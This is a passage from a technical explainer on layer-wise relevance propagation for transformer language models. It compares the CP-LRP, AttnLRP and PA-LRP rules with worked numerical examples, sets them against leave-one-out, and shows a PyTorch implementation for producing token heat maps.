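$$\frac{\text{Var}(z)}{\text{Var}(z) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the constant inside the normalisation. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

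Layer-wise relevance propagation can handle normalisation by treating the divisor (the standard deviation in LayerNorm, the root mean square in RMSNorm) as a constant. Division then only rescales each entry, so the entry's relevance passes through unchanged. The same holds for multiplication by the learned factors $\gamma_k$. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which is a linear operation, so the epsilon rule applies to it.

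The divisor depends on every entry, although the rule treats it as a constant. RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13), before any learned factors. If the second entry grows to 40, the first output shrinks to about 0.11, although the first input hasn't changed. The rule gives the second entry no relevance for this change. A token that affects the output mainly by making the vector longer, which shrinks the other entries after normalisation, would therefore get too low a score.

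### Relevance absorbed by biases

Add a bias of 1 to the earlier example with contributions of 6 and −2. The output becomes 5, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1.2 and −0.4 for the inputs and 0.2 for the bias. The bias is a learned constant and has no input token behind it, so this 0.2 never reaches the prompt. Achtibat and colleagues count it as preserved, since one can regard the bias as an extra neuron whose value is always 1. On that view, conservation holds in the form

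$$\Delta\ell = \sum_i R_i + R_{\text{bias}},$$

apart from the small amount that the stabilisers absorb. The token scores alone can add up to less than the logit difference, or to more if the biases favour the contrast token.

Both common ways of forcing the token scores to add up have drawbacks. The first is to divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, which can give relevance to a neuron whose value is zero. The epsilon rule in the layer before then divides that relevance by little more than $\epsilon$, and the scores explode. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on the softmax in attention, the scores reached $10^{15}$ in absolute value, compared with about 4 under their own rule. The second is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which can reverse the signs of the scores. With contributions of 2 and −3 and a bias of 4, the output is 3, but the contributions alone add up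 to −1. A relevance of 1 would then be split into −2 for the first input and 3 for the second.

Arras and colleagues point out that the sum can help find programming errors. In a model with every bias set to zero, the token scores of ordinary LRP should add up to the logit, so a gap suggests a bug. AttnLRP, however, also treats part of the attention softmax as a bias, so its scores need not add up to the logit even in a model with no bias parameters. Tan and colleagues accept this because they consider AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives. With AttnLRP, then, a score of 0.3 for a logit difference of 1.5 doesn't mean that the token accounts for 20% of the choice. To judge how much of the choice the map covers, a reader also needs the sum of all the scores.

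### Deep Taylor decomposition

The usual theoretical justification for these rules is deep Taylor decomposition. It replaces each operation $f$ in the network with a linear approximation around a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\, x_i + \tilde{b}.$$

The first part can be divided among the inputs. The remainder $\tilde{b}$ contains the constant terms and the approximation error, and it acts like a bias. For a linear layer, every reference point gives the epsilon rule without its stabiliser. For other operations, the result depends on the reference point. Bach and colleagues, who considered a Taylor expansion of a whole classifier, called this point "a free parameter". They recommended a point that is close to the actual input and leaves the classifier undecided, and noted that there may be several such points.

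AttnLRP expands different operations at different points. For the product $3 \times 2$, expansion at the actual input gives each factor 6 and leaves a remainder of −6. Dividing the remainder equally reduces each share to 3. Expansion at zero would give both factors nothing, because both derivatives are zero there. For normalisation, expansion at the actual input loses nearly all the relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues expand at zero. The slope of RMSNorm at zero is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or 1,000 for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. A vector with a root mean square of 1 actually passes through almost unchanged, so the approximation is wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The expansion still leads to the desired rule, because at zero each output depends only on its own input, which therefore receives all the relevance once the remainder is dropped.

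Achtibat and colleagues give a principle for handling the remainder. RMSNorm and multiplication output zero when their inputs are zero, so no bias should keep any relevance, but a softmax over $N$ zeros gives $1/N$ each, which resembles a real bias. The principle doesn't determine where to expand, though, and the expansion points look chosen to produce workable rules. The derivation therefore gives little independent reason to trust the resulting scores.

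## Passing relevance through attention

The rules so far keep relevance within each position. In the Japan itinerary, the backward pass begins at the last position, "halls", so without a rule for attention the whole logit difference would stay there. Earlier words such as "In" and "commas" can receive relevance only through the attention heads that carried their information forward.

The softmax calculates the attention weight $a_{ij}$ from a score, $z_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, and the head's output is

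$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j.$$

Each term in an attention head's output is the product of an attention weight and a value vector. Both depend on the input, and the two main variants of LRP for transformers divide the relevance between them differently. CP-LRP (conservative propagation LRP), which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, assigns all of it to the values. AttnLRP splits it equally between the values and the weights, then propagates the weights' share back to the queries and keys.

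A small invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the last position contributes 1.0 to the logit difference directly, through the residual stream, and a single head there attends to just two earlier tokens, A and B:

| Token | Score | Weight | Contribution at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

The head adds 2.5, so the logit difference is 3.5.

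### CP-LRP: constant weights

If the attention weights are constants, a head is just a linear layer that maps values to outputs, and the epsilon rule applies. Leaving out the stabiliser, entry $p$ of the value vector at position $j$ receives

$$R(v_{jp}) = \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\, R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(q_i) = R(k_j) = 0.$$

In the example, the last position gets 1.0, A gets 3.0 and B gets −0.5. These are the actual contributions, and they add up to 3.5.

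Ali and colleagues arrived at this rule by working out what gradient times input does in an attention head. The gradient follows the values and also the weights, and it credits both with the same output. If $c_j$ is the contribution of token $j$ at full weight, the scores exceed the head's contribution by

$$2\,\text{Cov}(z, c) = 2\Big(\sum_j a_j z_j c_j - \sum_j a_j z_j \sum_j a_j c_j\Big),$$

twice the covariance between scores and contributions under the attention weights. The factor of 2 arises because a score is itself a product, so the query and the key each receive the full amount. In the example the covariance is about 1.24. Gradient times input gives the last position 2.24, A 4.24 and B −0.5, a total of 5.97 for a logit difference of 3.5. The excess varies from head to head, so some heads would count for too much and others for too little.

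CP-LRP removes the excess by assigning no relevance to anything that determined the attention weights. This could hide the influence that an error analysis is meant to find. For example, the ban on commas might work by changing the query at "halls" so that an attention head there attends less to the opening phrase. CP-LRP would give the ban no relevance for that effect, however large. Achtibat and colleagues object that this makes the scores less faithful and prevents analysis of the queries and keys.

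### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

AttnLRP begins by splitting each product $a_{ij} v_{jp}$ equally, as it does in gated MLPs:

$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \epsilon}\, R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \epsilon}\, R(o_{ip}).$$

The stabiliser $\epsilon$ has the same sign as the output. In the example, A's value and weight each receive a relevance of 1.5, and B's each receive −0.25.

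The weights' half then has to cross the softmax. The slope of weight $j$ with respect to score $m$ is $a_{ij}(1 - a_{im})$ if $j = m$ and $-a_{ij}a_{im}$ otherwise. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the score, and summing over all the weights gives

$$R(z_{im}) = z_{im}\Big(R(a_{im}) - a_{im} \sum_{j} R(a_{ij})\Big).$$

For A this is 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.25), or about 0.62. B's score is zero, so B receives nothing here. Only 0.62 of the weights' 1.25 gets through the softmax, and the other 0.63 is lost.

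Finally, each score divides its relevance equally between the query and the key. With $r$ for an entry of these vectors and $s_{ijr} = q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{d_h}$ for its part of the score,

$$R(q_{ir}) = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{s_{ijr}}{2\,z_{ij} + \epsilon}\, R(z_{ij}), \qquad R(k_{jr}) = \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{s_{ijr}}{2\,z_{ij} + \epsilon}\, R(z_{ij}).$$

The last position receives 0.31 for its query, and A receives 0.31 for its key:

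| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Last position | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| A | 3.00 | 1.81 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Lost in the softmax | 0 | 0.63 |
| Total | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Most of the lost relevance comes from the part of the softmax that acts like a bias. If both scores were zero, each weight would still be 0.5 and the head would still contribute 1.0. The weights receive half of that contribution, which accounts for 0.5 of the loss. The remaining 0.13 is the error of the linear approximation.

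The error grows when a head concentrates on one token. If A's score were 10 instead of 1.10, its weight would be almost exactly 1. The softmax would be nearly flat at that point, so almost none of the weights' half of the relevance would pass through it. A would receive about 2 for a contribution of 4, and the query and key that produced the high score would receive practically nothing. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation and regard it as harmless inside attention because relevance still flows to the values, but half of what the head contributed disappears from the map.

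The factor $z_{im}$ causes a different weakness. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between attention scores, so attention scores of 0 for A and −ln 3 for B give the same weights as before, 0.75 and 0.25. The head's output and the CP-LRP scores are also unchanged. Under AttnLRP, however, the 0.31 for the key now goes to B, whose total rises from −0.25 to 0.06 even though its value counts against the target. B's positive score can be read as credit for its key, which helped the target by keeping B's weight low, but only if an attention score of zero is treated as neutral, and softmax gives zero no special status.

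### The case for AttnLRP in 2024

The original experiments covered language models released in 2022 and 2023 and older vision transformers. The main test replaced input tokens one after another with a neutral baseline, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant. If the scores are good, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, and Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between the two curves. For question answering they checked instead how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the annotated answer:

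| Model and task | Measure | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews (IMDB) | Area | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | Area | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, images | Area | 0.80 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions (SQuAD v2) | Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (SQuAD v2) | Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

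AttnLRP had the highest area score in all three of those tests, including against attention-based and perturbation-based methods. The Wikipedia result, from 4,000 samples with a context of 512 tokens, is the most relevant to next-token explanations. AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP there is large compared with the reported uncertainty of about 0.13.

It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the attention rule. The gap is widest for Mixtral, which routes each token through a few of several expert MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues link the gap to the softmax in this routing and to the model's gated MLPs. LLaMa 2 also has gated MLPs, so its results may also mix their effect with that of the attention rule. On Flan-T5, which they describe as having only standard attention layers, the gain was three percentage points. In the image model, changing the rule for linear layers raised CP-LRP from 2.53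 to the 6.06 in the table, a far larger effect than that of the treatment of attention. For such models, Achtibat and colleagues recommend the CP-LRP treatment of the softmax when efficiency is a priority.

The paper also compares individual heat maps. In one example, LLaMa 2-7b had to answer how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922, based on a Wikipedia passage. AttnLRP put the most relevance on the correct number in the passage, while CP-LRP put much of it on the marker at the start of the text and some on unrelated words. AttnLRP's map is cleaner but not necessarily more accurate, because the model may have drawn on the start marker. The question-answering scores have a similar limitation. They assume that the model used only the annotated answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't entirely accurate.

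### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Earlier work had shown that LRP can violate this requirement when a network contains certain activation functions or normalisation layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that AttnLRP's rule for products violates it too.

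Their proof uses the product of 2, 3 and 4. A program can compute it as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ or as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, and the result is 24 either way. Halving the relevance at each multiplication leads to different shares:

| Factor | $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

In the first version, 4 receives half of the 24, and the other two factors share the rest. In the second version, 2 receives half instead. Leave-one-out gives all three factors the same score, since setting any of them to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

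Achtibat and colleagues derived their rule for any number of factors, and for a single multiplication of three numbers it would give each of them 8. The result depends on the brackets only because the rule is applied to two factors at a time. In attention, the value therefore receives half the relevance, and the query and key receive at most a quarter each. These proportions reflect the order of the calculation, not which of the three mattered most. CP-LRP avoids the problem by always sending the full relevance to the value, which gives the same result with any brackets. However, queries and keys then receive no relevance, regardless of how much they contributed.

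To test whether the same trained model could receive two different maps, You and colleagues built a small network with linear attention, which multiplies queries, keys and values without a softmax. In a standard transformer, the softmax stands between the two multiplications, which prevents moving the brackets in this way. They trained the network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using images of 14 by 14 pixels and treating each pixel as one position in a sequence of 196. It classified 85% of the images correctly. Two versions with identical weights computed $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$.

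The AttnLRP maps of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, gave identical maps for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. A method can therefore pass the invariance test without agreeing with leave-one-out.

Some rearrangements of a real transformer have little or no effect on the attribution. For example, multiplying the query and key matrices together in advance leaves the attention scores unchanged, and the relevance that reaches the tokens changes only through the stabiliser. For an ordinary language model with a fixed program, the invariance result is mainly a reason not to read much into small differences between the relevance a token receives as a value and the relevance it receives as a query or key.

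### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues then compared the two variants on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, in versions trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. SST consists of short excerpts and IMDB of whole reviews. For each token, they blocked all attention to it and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They then calculated the correlation between these changes and the attribution scores for each text and averaged the results. They also ran a deletion test that, like the one from 2024, measured the gap between removing the least relevant and the most relevant text first:

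| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on the short texts and only marginally better on the long ones. You et al. suggest that tokens in long reviews may be more strongly correlated with each other.

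They see the softmax rule as a major cause of AttnLRP's lower agreement and describe two ways it can go wrong. When all the scores are equal, attention is spread evenly by default, which is not evidence about any particular token, but the rule still spreads relevance over the tokens. When the scores are large but similar, we learn little from small changes near the current point about what happens when a token is removed.

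The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because AttnLRP also halves the relevance of the values. This reduces the relevance that passes through attention relative to what stays in the residual stream. A variant that assigned half the relevance to the values and discarded the other half would show how much of the gap comes from the halving alone.

To find which layers caused the problem, You and colleagues used the CP-LRP rule in some layers and AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, switching only layer 10 to CP-LRP raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer, while switching only the first or the last layer made no difference. Switching layers 7 to 12 together gave 0.55, slightly more than the 0.52 for all twelve, and switching layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

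The IMDB results fit that conclusion less well. The correlation was 0.25 with AttnLRP in every layer and peaked at 0.30 when the first seven, eight or nine layers used the CP-LRP rule instead. Changing only the last two layers lowered it to 0.20. Changing the middle layers seems to help on both datasets, but changing the late ones helped only on SST.

The normalization could also affect the correlations. You and colleagues divided each map by its sum, which can be positive or negative if the map contains scores of both signs. Dividing by a positive sum leaves the correlation unchanged, but dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation.

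### What leave-one-out can settle

In the example with A and B, blocking attention to A leaves B with the full weight, and the logit difference falls from 3.5 to −1. Blocking attention to B instead raises it to 5. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 4.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Both LRP variants give scores with the same signs as these, and CP-LRP's scores are closer in size.

These scores also include the effect of redistributing the removed token's weight. If $\bar{c}$ is the head's total contribution, here 2.5, blocking token $j$ changes the output by

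$$\frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(c_j - \bar{c}).$$

The formula contains weights and contributions, but no queries, keys or scores. Blocking attention within a single layer therefore cannot test whether a method correctly divides the credit for the weights, which is where the variants mainly differ. If anything, the test favours CP-LRP, which uses the same quantities, but CP-LRP can also fail it because it doesn't subtract $\bar{c}$. If A and B both contributed 4, for example, blocking either would change nothing, but CP-LRP would still give them relevances of 3 and 1.

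Replacing a token's vector with zeros is another way to remove it, and it gives different answers. The position keeps a score of zero and therefore still takes up some attention:

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Attention blocked | Vector set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 1.00 | 1.31 | – | 2.5 |
| A | 3.00 | 1.81 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.25 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Zeroing the last position removes its direct contribution of 1.0 and its query. Without the query, both weights become 0.5 and the head contributes 1.0 instead of 2.5, so the total effect is 2.5. AttnLRP is a little closer to this total than CP-LRP because it assigns some relevance to the query. In the variation with scores of 0 and −ln 3, zeroing B lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3, which agrees with AttnLRP's small positive score for B. Blocking attention to B still raises the logit difference to 5, which agrees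 with CP-LRP's negative score. Because the two removal methods give B's effect opposite signs, which variant looks right depends on the method used.

Leave-one-out also conflicts with conservation. The effects of zeroing in the last table add up to 5.5. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, zeroing any factor removes the whole output of 24, so the three effects add up to 72. When inputs work together, removing any one of them can destroy their joint effect, so leave-one-out counts that effect several times. A method whose scores must add up to the output can at best match the relative sizes of the leave-one-out effects. Correlation is therefore the appropriate measure, but a correlation of 0.52 still leaves considerable disagreement.

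The deletion results for BERT give another reason not to treat leave-one-out as the correct answer. On IMDB, ranking text by leave-one-out scores gave a gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP variant. Leave-one-out may have been at a disadvantage because its scores came from removing single tokens, while the test deleted blocks of 16. Long reviews also tend to repeat their verdict, and leave-one-out underrates repeated cues. You et al. add that removing tokens can give the model inputs unlike its training data.

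Leave-one-out can still confirm that a token had the effect a map shows. For example, if the map gives "commas" a strongly negative score, blocking attention to the word should make the comma more likely. When both LRP variants and a removal test agree on a token, its role is fairly certain. If only AttnLRP gives a token a high score, the token may have acted through queries and keys, or the score may come from the softmax approximation. Blocking attention to one token cannot distinguish these possibilities in a single layer. Changing the token while holding the attention weights fixed would be more informative.

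The results from BERT do not show which variant is better for the models that Tan and colleagues studied. BERT reads text in both directions, and the test concerned one of two classes rather than the difference between two possible next tokens. Other comparisons on generative models favor different variants depending on the test.

### Relevance for positions

Queries and keys also depend on word order. A head that always attends to the preceding token may give "halls" a high weight because of its position rather than its meaning. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the attention weights, so its attributions leave out this influence. AttnLRP passes relevance through the weights to the query and key vectors and from there to the tokens, but it doesn't distinguish position from content.

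Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, proposed a variant called PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), which gives positions relevance of their own. The simplest case is a model such as BERT, which has a learned vector $p_i$ for each position and adds it to the token's embedding $e_i$. The rule for additions then gives the position

$$R(p_i) = \frac{p_i}{e_i + p_i + \epsilon}\, R(e_i + p_i),$$

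entry by entry. The original transformer used fixed sine and cosine values instead of learned vectors, and the same rule applies. Bakish and colleagues found that positions accounted for 9% to 22% of the relevance in three sizes of an image transformer. Anyone who reports only the embedding's share loses that part. Ali and colleagues avoided the loss by treating the sum of both vectors as the input, though a map of that kind cannot show the position's share separately.

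Most recent language models, including Qwen3, have no position vector and rotate the queries and keys instead. PA-LRP treats the rotation matrix at position $i$ as a factor in a product and gives it half the relevance of the rotated query $\tilde{q}_i$ and key $\tilde{k}_i$:

$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{k}_i).$$

It calculates this share in every layer and adds the results to the token's score. The share is always one half, whether or not the rotation affected the attention weight. Even a rotation by zero, which leaves the vector unchanged, would receive half. For rotary models, the positional score therefore mainly measures how much relevance passed through a position's queries and keys, and doesn't isolate the effect of word order.

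The argument that existing methods are unfaithful to position has a similar weakness. Bakish and colleagues give an example in which the output depends only on the positions of two tokens, not their content, and standard LRP assigns both tokens zero relevance. But their calculation omits the softmax. Both tokens have the same constant value, and softmax weights add up to one, so with a softmax the output would equal that constant whatever the positions. Their proof that PA-LRP conserves relevance also assumes that the underlying rules conserve it, which AttnLRP's softmax rule does not.

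In tests that added or removed tokens in order of relevance, PA-LRP mostly did better than AttnLRP, by small margins. With LLaMA 3 8B, PA-LRP's main score in the test that added tokens was 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP, and 0.562 on next-token prediction, compared with 0.559. The positional part alone scored 0.557 on next-token prediction, close to AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues interpret this as evidence that positions carry an important signal. For a rotary model, it may equally show that query and key relevance is a good guide to which tokens matter.

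PA-LRP also combines the scores differently, producing the final map by adding up only the positive entries of the token and position relevance across all layers. An ablation on LLaMa 2-7B with film reviews suggests that much of the gain depends on this sum. In the test that added tokens, PA-LRP scored 0.796 with the sum and 0.759 without it, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP.

PA-LRP discards negative entries in its last step, so its final map could never show a negative score for "commas". This is a serious drawback when explaining a logit difference. The positional rules would work without that step, but the published results give little reason to expect that they would then improve on AttnLRP.

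## Computing a token heat map in one backward pass

Achtibat and colleagues released AttnLRP with a software library, LXT, that originally calculated relevance explicitly, with a special backward function for every kind of layer. Arras and colleagues found a simpler way to get the same token scores, which is to change the gradients of three kinds of operation (activation functions, normalisation and products), run standard backpropagation, and then do one multiplication. They credit Eberle and colleagues with first using this approach for LRP on transformers in 2023. They extend it to AttnLRP and prove the equivalence rule by rule.

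### Which gradients change

Write $G(x)$ for the altered gradient of the logit difference with respect to any value $x$ in the network. The method works if relevance is always the value times this gradient:

$$R(x) = x\,G(x).$$

The equation holds at the output, where $G(\Delta\ell) = 1$ and the relevance is $\Delta\ell$. We then choose each operation's gradient so that the equation also holds at that operation's inputs.

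A linear layer needs no change. Its ordinary gradient is $G(a_j) = \sum_k w_{jk} G(z_k)$, and multiplying by $a_j$ gives the epsilon rule without its stabiliser:

$$R(a_j) = \sum_k a_j w_{jk}\, G(z_k) = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R(z_k).$$

The fraction appears only in the proof, and the program never divides by $z_k$, so it needs no stabiliser. Residual additions, the unembedding matrix and the rotation of queries and keys are also linear, so their gradients need no modification.

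The softmax in attention keeps its ordinary gradient too, because AttnLRP's softmax rule already is gradient times input.

For an activation function $f$, the program replaces the slope $f'(z)$ with the output divided by the input:

$$R(z) = z \cdot \frac{f(z)}{z}\, G(f(z)) = R(f(z)).$$

With SiLU this ratio is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which again requires no division by $z$.

For normalisation, LRP treats the divisor, $r$, as a constant, which makes the gradient $\gamma_k / r$:

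$$R(z_k) = z_k\, \frac{\gamma_k}{r}\, G(y_k) = R(y_k), \qquad y_k = \gamma_k z_k / r.$$

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, does this with `detach`, which keeps a value in the forward pass but stops gradients from flowing back through it. Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise the queries and keys inside each head, and the program must detach those divisors too.

That leaves products. For $y = ab$, the ordinary gradients are $b\,G(y)$ and $a\,G(y)$, and halving both gives each factor $R(y)/2$, as AttnLRP requires. Arras and colleagues achieve this by splitting the product into two equal parts and detaching one:

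$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\big]_{\text{detached}}.$$

The value of $y$ is unchanged, but only the first part has a gradient. The same change applies to the gated MLP, to attention weights times values, and to queries times keys. For CP-LRP, the program detaches the attention weights instead, so no gradient reaches the queries and keys.

The gradient passes through one attention product to reach the values and two to reach the queries and keys. A program can therefore run the attention calculation unchanged, then multiply the value gradients by 1/2 and the query and key gradients by 1/4. This is useful for long prompts because it works with fast attention routines that never store the full table of attention weights.

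### From prompt to heat map

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Change the activation functions, normalisation layers and products in the model's code, then load the model.
2. Switch off gradients for the model's weights, which saves memory.
3. Tokenize the input up to the position just before the target token, including everything the model had already written. In the Japan itinerary, the last token is "halls".
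4. Look up the token embeddings and switch on gradients for them. Token numbers are integers, so PyTorch cannot differentiate with respect to them directly.
5. Run the model forward and subtract the contrast token's logit from the target's at the last position.
6. Run one backward pass from this difference, multiply each embedding by its gradient entry by entry, and add up the products at each position.
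7. Save the raw scores. For display, leave out the special tokens and divide the rest by their largest absolute score.

In simplified Python:

```python
def half(x):                       # same value, half the gradient
    return 0.5 * x + (0.5 * x).detach()

# changes inside the model
act    = g * sigmoid(g).detach()   # SiLU
norm   = gamma * h / rms(h).detach()
gated  = half(act * v)
scores = half(q @ k.T / sqrt(d_h))
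head   = half(softmax(mask(scores)) @ values)

# one explanation
E = embedding(token_ids).detach().requires_grad_()
logits = model(inputs_embeds=E).logits[0, -1]
(logits[target] - logits[contrast]).backward()
R = (E.float() * E.grad.float()).sum(-1)[0]

# display
shown  = R[~special]
colour = shown / shown.abs().max()
```

The starting point of the backward pass deserves attention, because LXT's *Quickstart* uses the word "contrastive" for something else. Its GPT-2 example starts with 1 at the chosen token and $-1/N$ at every other token, where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. The quantity it explains is therefore

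$$\ell_{\text{tgt}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v \ne \text{tgt}} \ell_v,$$

the target's logit minus roughly the average logit. The tutorial describes this as equivalent to explaining the softmax output, but the softmax weights each alternative by its probability, while here an absurd continuation counts as much as " and". To ask why the model chose the comma over " and", the backward pass must start with 1 at the comma, −1 at " and" and 0 elsewhere, which the subtraction in the code above does automatically.

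### The two-token example

The example with tokens A and B, where the true logit difference is 3.5, shows what each change does:

| Change to the gradients | Last position | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 2.24 | 4.24 | −0.50 | 5.97 |
| Halve weights × values only | 1.62 | 2.12 | −0.25 | 3.49 |
| Halve both products (AttnLRP) | 1.31 | 1.81 | −0.25 | 2.87 |
| Detach the weights (CP-LRP) | 1.00 | 3.00 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

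Ordinary gradient times input overshoots the logit difference because it counts products twice. The second row comes from a program that mistakenly does not halve the product of queries and keys. Its total is almost exactly right because the surplus from this error happens to offset the loss in the softmax. The correct AttnLRP calculation has a total further from the logit difference, so a close match does not prove that an AttnLRP program works.

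### What a token score means

Tan and colleagues sum the signed relevance values in each token's embedding, which preserves the token's share of the total. Adding absolute values would avoid cancellation within a token, but the result would no longer show which candidate the token favoured.

A positive score means that the token supported the target over the contrast token, and a negative score means the opposite. Tan and colleagues colour these red and blue. Swapping the two candidates reverses every sign, so readers need to know which token was subtracted from which to interpret a map. When the model makes an error, a negative score can mark a token that counted against the error but was outweighed by others. In an example from LXT's tutorial, a BERT classifier wrongly accepted a sentence containing "they has lots of parameters" as grammatical, even though "has" received a negative score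 for the label "acceptable".

Tokenizers often split a long word such as "Shakespearean" into pieces. Since the scores are shares of the same quantity, the word's score is the sum of its pieces' scores. If three pieces had scores of −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the word would score −0.4. Averaging would give about −0.13, and would make words look weaker just because the tokenizer splits them into more pieces. Scores can also be summed over phrases and whole instructions, though a long passage can reach a high total through many small scores.

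### Special tokens and the colour scale

Language models often attend heavily to a token with little content, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token. Tan and colleagues found that the beginning-of-sequence token and other special tokens often received disproportionately high relevance for this reason, so they show these tokens in grey and leave them out of the scaling.

Suppose the first token in the Japan itinerary had a relevance of 12, while "In" had 1.2 and "commas" had −0.9. Dividing all scores by 12 would leave "In" at 0.10 and "commas" at about −0.08, both nearly invisible on the heat map. Excluding the first token when setting the scale would change the divisor to 1.2, giving 1.00 and −0.75.

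The second map is easier to read but doesn't show that the first token had ten times the relevance of any word, which can change the diagnosis. In one case from the mathematics benchmark MATH, Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers and found that the beginning-of-sequence token dominated the model's preference for the wrong token, while the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. A heat map scaled without that token would still show some word of the reasoning in full colour.

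The first token's relevance resembles the share that a bias absorbs. In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every prompt that starts with that token. The rest of the prompt affects only how much later positions attend to it. Readers could see how much the colours leave out if each map were published with the first token's raw score, the largest ordinary score, the sum of all scores and the logit difference.

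The propagation rules may also exaggerate the sink. In its list of supported models, LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* marks Qwen3 as experimental, with the note "Attribution skewed toward first token", but has no such note for Qwen2, Llama 2 and 3, or Gemma 3. The benchmark errors that Tan and colleagues collected came from Qwen3 models, except for one set from Olmo-3-7B-Think that they used to study training. Leaving out the first token only changes the display if the skew reflects how these models work. But if the propagation rules cause the skew, the scores of ordinary tokens may also be wrong, and rescaling cannot correct them.

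### Testing an implementation

The altered model should produce the same logits as the original, apart from rounding, because the changes don't affect the forward pass. The contrastive map should also equal the map for the target's logit minus the map for the contrast token's logit. Checking this second property takes two extra backward passes and catches mistakes in the starting point or in the order of subtraction.

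Arras and colleagues suggest a sum check with every bias set to zero. For CP-LRP, this check tests the linear layers, activation functions and normalisation together. The scores must add up to the logit difference of the model without biases, not that of the original model. In GPT-2 and BERT, the sum must include the relevance of the position vectors, or a correct program will fail the check.

Checking AttnLRP takes more than summing the token scores, as the table above shows. With all biases at zero, only the softmaxes can add or remove relevance, so a program can record how much enters and leaves each one. The net loss over all heads and layers should equal the gap between the sum of the token scores and the logit difference. Another option is to compare the scores with those from LXT's explicit version on a short prompt.

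These checks need adequate numerical precision. Arras and colleagues used double precision for every model except Llama-3.2-3B, which they ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. They report that precision made almost no difference to how well the scores identified the subject of a verb, but a method can rank the right word first even if its sums are slightly off. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so the difference between two logits in that range can be noticeably wrong. This rounding affects the logit difference that the scores' sum is checked against, but not the heat map, because the backward pass starts from 1 and −1 regardless. The easiest solution is to run the checks in 32-bit precision or higher.

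### Cost and software

An explanation always takes one forward and one backward pass, but each pass takes longer for a longer prompt. The implementation by Arras and colleagues was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the explicit version of LXT on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are medians over 1,000 sentences, measured on two types of graphics processor.

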